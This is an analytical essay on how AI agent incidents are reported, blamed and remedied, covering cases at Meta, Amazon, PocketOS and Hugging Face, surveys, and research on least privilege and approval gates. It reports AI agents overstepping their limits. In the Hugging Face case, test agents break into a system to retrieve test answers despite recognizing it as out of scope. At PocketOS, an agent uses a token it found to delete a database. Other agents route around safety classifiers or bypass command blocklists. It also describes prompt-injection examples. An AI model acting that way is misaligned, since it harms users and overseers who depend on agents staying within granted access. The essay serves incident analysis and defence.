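Experiments suggest that the subject of a sentence affects who gets the blame. In *Subtle Linguistic Cues Influence Perceived Blame and Financial Liability* (2010), Caitlin Fausey and Lera Boroditsky gave people slightly different descriptions of the same accidents. Some made a person the subject, as in "she toppled the candle", while others described the event without an agent, as in "the candle toppled". Participants blamed the person more and set higher financial penalties after reading the first kind. The effect persisted when they could watch a video of the event.

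Those accidents involved people, but Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) tested descriptions of AI in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, using a computer-generated portrait that sold at auction. They described the AI either as a tool or as something closer to an agent with a will of its own. The second description led participants to see the AI as more human-like, and this changed how they divided responsibility and credit between the system and the people who had worked with it.

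Neither experiment involved a workplace accident with an AI agent, so the size of any effect on readers of the Meta story is unknown. But both suggest that readers would judge the incident differently if the headline said "a rogue AI caused it" rather than "an employee followed wrong advice", even if the articles were identical.

Newsroom guidance addresses part of the problem. In 2023 the Associated Press added a chapter on AI to its stylebook, which many news organizations follow. The chapter advises journalists to avoid language that gives AI systems human characteristics. A strict editor might remove "rogue" or "decided" but would rightly keep "The agent posted a reply without approval," because it describes an action that somebody can check in a log. But a writer can follow this advice and still leave out the employee who acted on the agent's advice or the role that allowed the deletion.

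### When the nearest person takes the blame

Blame can also fall too heavily on a person. Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that a human operator can take the blame for an accident even when they had little control over what the system did. This protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

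One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand. They made serious mistakes, but years of automated flying had given them little practice at this, and the system had handed over control just when the flying became difficult. Blaming only pilot error leaves out how the aircraft's design and the pilots' training made those mistakes likely.

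People may assign blame this way even without a company's encouragement. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers Are Blamed More than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes*, asked participants about hypothetical crashes in which a person and a car shared control. Participants blamed whichever one had made an error, but when both had, they blamed the car less. The Meta incident resembles the case in which both erred, because the agent gave a wrong answer and an employee failed to check it.

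Amazon has not disclosed who configured the role, so its phrase "user error" could create a moral crumple zone. If another team set up the role, the phrase shifts blame for that team's mistake to the engineer at the keyboard. The phrase is much fairer if the engineer knowingly chose an overly broad role.

The idea fits Meta's statement less well. Unlike a pilot whose autopilot has just switched off, the engineer Meta blamed had real control over whether to follow the advice. The engineer probably had no control over how much data a single mistake could expose. Meta did not publicly blame the colleague who ran the agent. A retelling that merges the two engineers loses this distinction, because one person then asks the question, runs the agent and bears all the blame.

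Operators can still be to blame under Elish's idea. A developer who read gitshot's warning and still used it to upload a customer's records would deserve much of the blame, far more than one who asked for a screenshot and never learned that the agent had created a public repository. A company's incident report might describe both cases as user error.

### One incident in two databases

News reports also feed databases that researchers use to count incidents. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find and classify news about AI. Its entry, *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident*, opens by attributing the exposure to the advice and unapproved action of "a rogue AI agent". It omits the employee who acted on the advice. The text is labeled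 as AI-generated and carries a notice that it does not represent the official views of the OECD or its members.

The entry's reason for classifying the event as an incident refers to "Meta's OpenClaw", although Meta's tool was only similar to OpenClaw. It also mentions agents that attacked company systems, disrupted operations and stole data. Nothing like that happened in the forum case. The software probably worked from an article about several incidents and treated them as one, since the passage refers to "other similar cases". The stated reasons overstate what happened at Meta, but the event would probably still qualify as an incident because unauthorized employees could open the data.

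Daniel Atherton edited the AI Incident Database's entry on the same event, *Incident 1471*. Its description uses "reportedly" and "allegedly" throughout and mentions the employee who followed the advice. But the entry relies on a single article, from The Verge. It dates the incident to 18 March, the day Meta confirmed the event to The Information, though the exposure had happened the week before. Its standard form also lists Meta's users among those the system allegedly harmed, although Meta maintains that nobody mishandled their data.

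Both databases count this as one incident, but a researcher sorting incidents by cause would classify it differently depending on which one they used. The OECD's text suggests an attack by autonomous software, while the other database's text suggests that a person followed bad advice.

### From 7,246 records to 188 cases

The largest attempt to count harm by companies' agents comes from the data security company Cyera. Halamish and Tokarev (2026), in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, explain how they arrived at the figures:

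1. They collected 7,246 publicly reported records from September 2023 to May 2026. Their sources included the AI Incident Database, OECD trackers, the security press and discussion threads.
2. They used a series of prompts to Claude Opus 4.7 to clean the records, pick out relevant cases and group them.
3. Cyera's research team reviewed the results by hand and made adjustments.
4. This left 344 cases relevant to companies, 188 of which caused harm without any outside attacker.

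The researchers discarded about 95% of the 7,246 records. That is sensible for such a mixed collection, but the result depends heavily on the rules for keeping a case, which the article does not set out. The total is also a poor measure of how common the problem is, because most of the records concern something else.

The categories don't match either total. Halamish and Tokarev list 59 cases of poor access control or bypassed safeguards, 22 of exposed data and 137 of real-world damage:

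59 + 22 + 137 = 218

That is 30 more than 188 and 126 fewer than 344. Some of the 188 cases may appear in two categories, or the categories may cover only part of the 344. The article doesn't explain the differences. It also gives 188 as both the number of cases without an attacker and the number in companies' production environments. These could be the same cases, but the two counts measure different things.

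The collection may count some events more than once. Halamish and Tokarev mention three separate incidents in which an agent stuck in a loop ran up a $47,000 bill. The matching amounts could be a coincidence, or the three reports could be versions of one story. The financial harm category has only 19 cases, so two duplicates would make up more than a tenth of it.

Some entries rest on a single person's report. In one, a user reported on GitHub that Claude Code had moved about 1,446 units of a digital currency between the user's own trading accounts after being asked to close a single position. The report may well be accurate, and it describes a clear case of an agent doing more than it was asked. But it appears to concern one person's trading, so it doesn't fit well in a study of companies.

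Other incidents are less clearly the work of an agent. Halamish and Tokarev blame the March 2026 leak of Claude Code's source code on "an agent acting faster than anyone could catch it". But their explanation, that a debug file pointed to Anthropic's internal repository, describes a mistake in publishing the software, and they identify no agent that made it. They also include the exposure of 3.7 million customer records from a chatbot at the retailer Sears. They attribute it to a publicly accessible database or interface, which can be left open whether or not a chatbot is connected to it.

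Cyera's article, published on 28 May, gives the most dramatic versions of the well-known cases. For Amazon, it describes two outages linked to AI tools and a Kiro agent that "autonomously decided" to delete and recreate part of a live environment. It omits Amazon's objection that the cause was a misconfigured role and its denial that a second event affected AWS. For PocketOS, the article reports that some recent data was permanently lost, although Railway had recovered the full database by the time the article was published.

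Halamish and Tokarev also report a steep rise. They found only 27 public cases from January to November 2025 and a sharp increase from December. They connect the rise to the spread of coding agents, which is probably right as far as it goes. But the number of public reports depends on three things. If companies give agents n tasks, a share p of them causes harm, and a share q of the harmful cases becomes public, then the expected number of reports is

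n × p × q

Reports would increase tenfold if companies gave agents ten times as much work, even if the agents were no more likely to cause harm. They would also increase if journalists and users became more interested in such incidents. Readers can't tell from the count alone which of these caused an increase. Halamish and Tokarev believe that q, the share of incidents that become public, is low, especially for exposed secrets and excessive permissions, because companies often fix such problems quietly or never notice them. The true number of incidents could therefore be much higher than their count, even if some of the cases they included don't belong in it.

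### What the surveys asked

Surveys don't rely on public reports because they ask companies directly, but their results depend on the question. The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, surveyed 445 IT and security professionals in September and November 2025. In the resulting report, *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), 53% said that agents had exceeded their intended permissions. Zenity, which sells security software for AI agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire, but the CSA's own analysts interpreted the answers.

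A respondent asked about "intended permissions" could answer yes for at least two reasons. An agent may have done something nobody approved, or someone may have granted it more access than its job needed. The remedies differ, and neither problem has to involve harm. In a separate question, 47% reported a security incident involving an agent in the past year.

In the same press release, Zenity's chief executive, Ben Kliger, calls scope violations "routine for 9 in 10 organizations". This seems to be based on the 8% of respondents who said their agents never exceed their permissions. The other 92% presumably include people who chose an answer such as "rarely" or didn't know, since only 53% reported that their agents had exceeded their permissions. Just 16% had high confidence in their ability to detect threats specific to agents, so few respondents were in a good position to know.

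In September 2026, two outlets reported another survey as evidence of rogue agents (Cawley, *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue*, 2026; The News International, *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent went rogue*, 2026). The polling company Harris had questioned 685 chief information officers (CIOs) in eight countries for Dataiku, which sells software for building and managing AI. In the UK, 53% had seen an agent break company policy in a way that affected the business or its customers, compared with 31% across all eight countries.

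This question is more specific than the CSA's because it requires both a broken policy and a consequence. It still doesn't establish that an agent was rogue in the strict sense, since the agent may never have received the policy. An assistant that offers a customer a discount above the permitted limit breaks company policy whether it ignored the limit or never received it.

The British figure also rests on a fairly small sample. If Harris questioned about the same number of people in each country, the UK group had around 86 CIOs. The usual 95% margin of error for a result of 53% would then be

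1.96 × √(0.53 × 0.47 / 86) ≈ 0.105

or about 10 or 11 percentage points either way. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the gap between 53% and 31%. British companies may have more incidents, or their CIOs may notice or admit more of them.

Other surveys produced both lower and higher figures. VentureBeat cites one by the identity security company Saviynt. *Half of Firms Report AI Agent Security Incidents* (DIGIT, 2026) covers research by the software company Gravitee, and *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on a survey by the research firm EMA. *88% of UK firms have had an “agentic security incident”* (Kelly, 2026) uses a figure from the software company ServiceNow. The highest figure comes from an Economist Enterprise (2026) survey of more than 800 people, which the data security company Rubrik supported.

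| Reported in | Company or firm behind the survey | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The News International | Dataiku | An agent broke company policy and affected the business or customers | 31% (UK: 53%) |
| VentureBeat | Saviynt | Agents showed unintended or unauthorized behaviour | 47% |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Zenity | A security incident involved an agent in the past year | 47% |
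| DIGIT | Gravitee | Agent security incidents | Half |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Zenity | Agents exceeded their intended permissions | 53% |
| Mascellino | EMA | Agents acted beyond their intended scope | 65% |
| Kelly | ServiceNow | An "agentic security incident" in the last year (UK) | 88% |
| Economist Enterprise | Rubrik | A "disruptive agent-related incident" | 98% |

Differences in wording probably explain much of the spread from 31% to 98%, but not all of it, because the surveys questioned different people at different times. The two British figures appeared within a month of each other and differ by 35 points. An "agentic security incident" could include an attack on an agent or a blocked attempt to open a file, and neither necessarily breaks company policy or affects a customer.

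None of these questions, as reported, covers whether an agent knowingly crossed a limit. Many companies could not have answered such a question, because they would need to know both what the agent did and what instructions it had received. In the Dataiku survey, only 49% of British CIOs could produce an audit trail of an agent's actions.

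## How to find the failure behind a headline

Anyone with a few news reports about an agent incident can usually learn more than the headlines tell them, if they take the facts in a sensible order. Surapani and colleagues suggest checking every tool call for whose authority it uses, for what task, through which handovers, at which service, under what limits and with what audit evidence. Their list is for engineers who can stop the call. Someone reading about it afterwards has less to go on and does better to start with facts and leave the judgments until later:

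1. Whose credential did the agent use, and what did it permit? This comes first because it separates misused access from a break-in or a stolen token, which need different repairs. It also leaves little room for opinion, since some system accepted the credential and may have logged it.
2. What had people asked the agent to do, and what had they forbidden? It is best to settle this before looking closely at what the agent did, because after an accident it is easy to read a prohibition into instructions that contained none. Comparing the answer with what the credential permitted gives the excess access.
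3. Which step caused the harm, and who took it? This is the step after which data was exposed or lost. A person may have taken it even if the agent did something wrong earlier. Knowing what was permitted and approved makes it possible to describe what was wrong with the step.
4. Did text from outside supply the instruction? An agent may read hundreds of documents, and only those it read before the harmful step can have led to it, so the step has to be known first.
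5. Would a person or a plain script with the same access have done the same? This comparison needs all the earlier answers. If a script doing the job in the usual way would have caused the same harm, the access or the service is at fault. If a careful person with the same information would have done it, the information is. If neither would have, the agent's own choice mattered.
6. Which single change would have prevented the harm? Each earlier answer suggests a candidate. To test one, go through the steps again with the change in place and see whether the harm still happens, not only whether the agent's part in it disappears.

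### Where to look for answers

The log of the system that received the request is the best evidence about the credential and the harmful step. Outsiders rarely see these logs, so they depend on what the company publishes. A company's internal review can be much more detailed than its press statement. Amazon says it uses its review process, Correction of Error, for incidents regardless of their effect on customers. In its public statement about the Cost Explorer outage, Amazon blames a misconfigured role but doesn't say who configured it or what Kiro did.

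Among court filings, sworn testimony and internal documents filed as exhibits are stronger evidence than a complaint, which contains what one side hopes to prove. Regulators' notices about data breaches tend to be good sources for dates, types of data and numbers of people affected, but they seldom cover an agent's instructions.

People involved in an incident often know what they asked the agent to do and what they lost, but not how a supplier's system works, so it helps to read their account alongside the supplier's reply, as with Jer Crane and Railway. Some of what they report may also come from the agent, which is why The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises readers to treat the details with some skepticism.

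The product's name may not be enough to tell whether an approval gate was on. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions have started in auto mode on every plan since version 2.1.283, but only on some plans before that. A setting in the user's files overrides that default, and an option typed when starting the program overrides both. An investigator therefore needs the version, the settings and the command that started the session.

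News reports are useful for finding first-hand sources, but their details need checking against those sources. PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI* attributes two outages to Kiro, but the Financial Times linked the earlier one to a different assistant, Amazon Q Developer. GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools* refers to "tools" in the plural, which fits the Financial Times report better.

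### Established, disputed or undisclosed

Each answer should go down under one of three labels:

- Established: a log or published document supports it, outsiders can check it, a company admits something that hurts its own case, or a named person with first-hand knowledge reports it and nobody in a position to know objects.
- Disputed: people in a position to know contradict each other.
- Undisclosed: nobody in a position to know has answered publicly. A claim from unnamed employees that the company neither confirms nor denies belongs here, with the claim noted beside it.

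A reasonable guess can appear next to "undisclosed" but shouldn't replace it. Because writers dropped that distinction, later articles reported the guess that Meta's agent held valid credentials as fact.

Using the same hedge for every claim protects a report from error but hides which claims are well established. The AI Incident Database, for example, applies "reportedly" and "allegedly" to the whole Meta incident, although Meta has confirmed that an incident took place.

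Answers also need dates, because later findings can change them. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) relays OpenAI's statement of 21 July that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face to retrieve answers to a test. The later investigation by Wijk and colleagues found a different main motive and about 700 participants. Both numbers can be right, because many copies of one model can run at the same time, but a reader of the July account could easily have assumed there were only two agents.

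### Five incidents compared

| Event | Credential and what it permitted | Asked and forbidden | Harmful step | Instruction from outside | Person or script with the same access | One change that would have prevented the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Undisclosed; probably permitted posting | Established: analyse a question. Undisclosed: any ban on posting | Established: an employee acted on the advice | Undisclosed; none reported | Disputed: Meta says a person could have given the same advice | A colleague's check of the employee's change, if it caught the error |
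| Amazon | Established: an engineer's role, broader than expected | Undisclosed; reportedly to resolve a fault | Undisclosed; reportedly Kiro's deletion of an environment | Undisclosed; none reported | Disputed: Amazon says any tool could have done it | A second person's refusal to allow the deletion |
| PixelLeak | Established: developers' GitHub accounts, which could create public repositories | Established: show reviewers a change. No ban reported | Established in some cases: an agent's public upload. Undisclosed: how many uploads developers made themselves | No attacker reported; some agents used gitshot | A person could have attached the picture in a browser; a script running gitshot would have leaked it | A private way to attach pictures from the terminal |
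| PocketOS | Established: a token the agent found, which reached the whole account | Established: a task in the test environment. Probably forbidden: destructive git commands | Established: the agent's request to delete a volume | Undisclosed; none reported | Any program with the token could delete the volume, but an ordinary script would not have searched for the token | A delay before deletion takes effect |
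| Hugging Face | Established: nobody had given the agents access | Established: solve test tasks; the agents recognized the attack as out of scope | Established: the agents broke in | Agents gave each other orders; no outsider reported | An ordinary test script would not have organized an attack | A test environment with no way out to the internet |

The last two columns are judgments, so they depend on how well the other columns are filled in. "None reported" in the column on outside instructions is weak evidence that there were none, because hardly anyone has published what these agents read.

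Only the Hugging Face row begins with no access, so that incident cannot be a delegated-permission failure. PocketOS remains a borderline case, and in the Meta row a person took the harmful step.

### The Amazon row step by step

The credential is easy to identify. Amazon told The Stack, in *AWS adds safeguards, denies AI agent caused outage*, that an engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected. The Financial Times's sources also described broad permissions. Amazon and those sources disagree about almost everything else, so their agreement here is good evidence, and the entry for the credential is "established".

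The agent's instructions are harder to determine. The newspaper's sources said engineers let the agent resolve an issue without intervention. Kiro asks before acting by default, but that doesn't show how this engineer had set it up. Nobody has published the request or any limits on it, so the entry for instructions is "undisclosed".

The only evidence for the harmful step is the sources' claim that Kiro deleted and recreated the environment. Amazon lists services that the outage did not affect, such as computing and storage, but neither confirms nor denies the deletion. Companies leave things out of statements for many reasons, so this omission does not confirm the claim, which stays listed beside "undisclosed".

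No account mentions planted text. Ruling it out would require a record of what Kiro read before it acted, and no such record is public.

The comparison of the agent with a person or script is disputed. A script could have deleted the environment only if somebody had written that command into it or told it to run one. An engineer might have chosen the same repair. Amazon argued that any tool could have done it, but gave no figure for how often engineers choose that repair.

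The last step is to find the change that would have prevented the incident. A narrower role would have worked if the repair didn't require permission to delete. A second person's approval could have worked even if the repair did require it, provided that person saw the deletion itself. Amazon announced "mandatory peer review for production access", which may be a weaker check. If a colleague approves only the engineer's access to the live system, the agent can still choose a destructive command that nobody else reviews.

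### Headlines the evidence supports

- Meta: Company and user data opened to unauthorized Meta staff after an employee followed wrong advice that an AI agent had posted without approval.
- Amazon: An AWS cost-tracking tool failed in one region after engineers let an AI agent make changes, sources say, while Amazon blames a role with too much access.
- PixelLeak: Internal screenshots from over 300 organizations ended up on public GitHub pages, some because AI agents put them there, a security firm says.
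- PocketOS: An AI agent deleted a software company's live database using a token from an unrelated file, and the hosting company later recovered the data.
- Hugging Face: Hundreds of OpenAI's test agents joined a break-in at Hugging Face despite recognizing that it was out of scope, investigators find.

These headlines are longer than most in newspapers. If one has to be shortened, the source of a disputed claim should be cut last.

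### Matching the remedy to the failure

Zhou and Zhang divide recent research on controlling agents' access into four areas: turning a task into enforceable rules, recording who acts for whom, checking actions where they take effect, and tracking data after an agent has read it. Controls in one area can work perfectly and still miss a failure that belongs to another, as when a system correctly records who posted something but doesn't stop the post from going out.

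| What the answers show | Remedy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The credential permitted more than the task needed | Narrower access that expires sooner | Some tasks need the dangerous right |
| Nobody can tell the agent's actions from the user's | A separate identity for the agent | It identifies the agent but doesn't stop it |
| A copy reached people who may not see the original | A check on who can read the destination | Screenshots and summaries often carry no list of permitted readers |
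| The agent acted before anyone agreed | An approval gate that software enforces | People approve by habit, and the agent may find another route |
| A stranger's text led to the action | Separation of untrusted text from authority | Some honest tasks depend on outside text |
| The agent searched for other access or crossed a limit it had recognized | A change to the model, together with isolation | Nobody can test the model in every situation |

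Not every incident fits exactly one row. PocketOS needed both a narrower token and a model that would stop when a credential failed. A check on the destination is the closest fit for PixelLeak, because the developers were entitled to create a public repository and only the choice of audience was wrong.

Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) recommends giving an agent narrow roles and a managed identity, which the company's own login system issues and controls. The roles, rather than the identity, limit what the agent can do. Even with its own identity, Meta's agent could have posted the same reply unless the forum had a rule against posts from agents.

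A limit can also get lost on its way from the person to the system that should enforce it. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user lets an agent send one summary to Alice, but the login system translates this into a credential for sending mail. The mail service then correctly accepts a message to Bob. If P is the set of actions the systems permit and A the set that somebody has approved, a safe translation requires

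P ⊆ A

Checking each agent's credential separately may not keep their combined actions within what the user authorized. Suppose a user wants to buy one item, and their agent passes the job to two others, each with permission to buy one. Both stay within their limits, but the user ends up with two items. The remedy is a shared record in which an agent reserves the purchase before making it.

### Testing narrower access

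*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025), one of the systems Zhou and Zhang survey, tries to work out the least access a task needs. It uses the OAuth scopes that services already offer, compares which operations each scope allows, and treats a scope that allows more as more sensitive. When the agent submits a plan, MiniScope calculates the smallest set of permissions that covers it and asks the user for any that are missing. It also keeps the user's credentials away from the agent and checks every call.

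They tested this on ten real services, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom, with requests written by a language model. For comparison, they had language models choose the scopes. Commercial models found the smallest set for 70–83% of requests and open models for 20–34%. When the commercial models were wrong, they usually chose scopes that gave too much access.

On tasks involving several services, the calculation raised the average time from about 4.9 seconds to 5.2. Having GPT-5 choose the scopes instead raised it to 20.5 seconds and added about six cents per request.

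The larger drawback was how often users were interrupted. Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail use with four kinds of user, from one who always grants permanent permission to one who only ever grants it for a single use. These simulated users had to confirm between 18% and 60% of requests. One needed a quarter as many confirmations as under a system that asked about every operation separately. No real people took part, so the test couldn't measure how many would read the questions. It also didn't measure how many tasks failed because a user refused.

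Using the same calculation, Zhu and colleagues found six connections in ChatGPT and Claude, products people were already using, that requested more access than their listed functions needed. ChatGPT's connection to Gmail allowed 50 operations when 32 would have been enough. The extra operations included changing and deleting emails, though the product described its functions as read-only.

The method can restrict an agent only as finely as its permission groups allow. A typical Slack permission allows messages to anyone in the workspace, so an agent that needs to write to one colleague can write to all of them. Zhu and colleagues could add limits on recipients but worry that users would tire of approving them. The method also wouldn't have stopped the PocketOS agent from using a token it found elsewhere on the laptop, because that request would have bypassed the check.

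A task may not have a single smallest set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that *MiniScope* does not discuss whether its answer is unique. Suppose an agent can find a meeting time by reading either the user's email or calendar. Neither permission includes the other, so calling one smaller requires deciding which data is more private.

The access a task needs also depends on the agent's plan, so Zhou and Zhang suggest searching first for a plan that works within the agent's existing access and asking for more only if no such plan exists. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) likewise argues that agents should consider privilege while planning. In most current systems, the agent learns about an access limit only when it blocks an action.

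### Testing approval gates

The study of overeager coding agents by Qu and colleagues gives some idea of how asking first affects overstepping and task completion. Across about 7,500 runs, OpenHands, which asks before continuing, overstepped in 0.2–4.5% of runs, depending on the model, while the three products that continued without asking overstepped in 5.4–27.7%. OpenHands also completed 74.8% of tasks, compared with 69.9–73.5% for the others.

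The figures for OpenHands leave out runs that timed out, so they may hide a downside of the approval gate, which could make runs stall. The products also differ in more than whether they ask for approval, so we can't attribute the whole gap in overstepping to the gate.

In ordinary use, a gate can fail because it doesn't check each request closely enough. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) found that common frameworks for building agents control which tools an agent has, but by default don't check whether a particular call is authorized, so an agent with a payment tool could pay anyone. *CAGE* (2026) cites a stress test of Claude Code's auto mode in which the classifier missed many risky actions on ambiguous infrastructure tasks. Sometimes the agent could also make the same change through a tool the classifier didn't check.

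Lists of forbidden commands have a similar problem, because there are usually several ways to do the same thing on a computer. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviews 39 papers on protecting the machines agents run on. In one, researchers collected 1,709 such lists from GitHub, had a language model propose ways around them and tried the proposals in an isolated environment. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were fragile, depending on the kind of bypass.

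In another paper, a strict check before each action did much better, cutting attackers' success rate from 74.6% to zero. That result assumes that nobody has tampered with the checking software. It also covers attacks, and most of the incidents in the table involved no attacker. Rashidi found no access-control paper in the review that dealt with agents overstepping on harmless tasks, and no enforcement method that allowed for mistakes by the person who writes the rules. If Amazon's account is right, its outage began with that kind of mistake.

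### Keeping outside text from giving orders

*ToolFence* (2026) explains why ignoring every request that arrives in a document, email or web page blocks honest work, even though it would be the simplest way to stop a stranger's text from directing an agent. A user may ask an agent to log in to a website that sends a code to the user's mailbox and tells the agent to fetch it. The instruction comes from outside, but the agent can't finish the job without following it.

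Some attacks are easy to detect because they direct the agent to a tool the task doesn't need. For example, a user might ask for a summary of a Slack conversation that includes a message containing an instruction to search a cloud drive. An attack is harder to detect when a user asks the agent to pay a bill and a planted message supplies a different account number. The agent uses the expected tool whether or not the account number is genuine, so software has to check where the number came from.

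Zhou and Zhang describe CaMeL, a system that separates planning from reading, tracks which source each value came from, and checks those sources before a tool runs. They stress that a source can be trustworthy for one purpose but not another. For example, a company directory may supply Alice's address, but an entry in it can't authorize sending her the payroll.

Isolation also adds delay. According to Rashidi, IsolateGPT, a system that keeps connected applications apart, slowed most of its test queries by less than 30%. That is far more than the delay from *MiniScope*'s calculation, though the two systems protect against different things. Neither IsolateGPT nor CaMeL is an obvious remedy for the five incidents in the table, since nobody has reported an outsider's instruction in any of them.

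### What the method cannot settle

The question about a single preventing change can suggest that an incident had a single cause. Suppose harm H happens only if the access was too broad (B), the agent chose a destructive step (C) and nobody checked it (N):

H = B ∧ C ∧ N

Removing any one of the three causes would have prevented all the harm. By that measure each contributed 100%, so it makes no sense to divide the harm among them by percentage. A company that fixes one cause has good reason to expect that this exact accident won't recur, but less reason to tell the public that the other two played no part.

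Which cause to repair then depends on cost, reliability and how many other accidents the repair would prevent. Blame is a separate question, because the cheapest repair may fall to a supplier who did nothing wrong, such as a hosting company that adds a delay to protect customers from accidents involving their own tokens.

Hindsight makes a missing control look more obvious than it was, because the company would have had to introduce it without knowing which action would go wrong. If its agents make 10,000 deletions a month and one is harmful, requiring approval for every deletion would produce 9,999 unnecessary requests, and approval fatigue would make reviewers more likely to miss the harmful one. Before recommending a control, an investigator should estimate how often it would have interrupted work in an ordinary month.

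Repeating the task with and without the agent's suspected mistake can help, but only if the set-up is the same, including the software version. In *Permission Denied* (2026), an evaluation of coding agents under strict access rules, the researchers had kept one version of Claude Code for all their Claude models, but Claude Opus 5 failed under it before receiving any usable response. They moved that model to a newer version and did not count the failures against it. Someone who reruns an incident months later may likewise not be testing the software that caused it.

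Finally, companies choose which details to disclose and which to leave out. Meta has described the bot label and the employee's failure to check, which support its view that a person could have prevented the incident. It has not disclosed the agent's credential or whether a gate existed, which might support a different view. R2 Copilot (2026) reports that Meta presents its quick Sev 1 rating as proof that its data protection works. The rating suggests that Meta took the exposure seriously once staff had found it, but it doesn't explain why one employee's action could expose the data.

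The agent, the company or the employee may still be at fault even if a row is full of "undisclosed" entries. A single log or internal review could change several entries at once, including the remedy.
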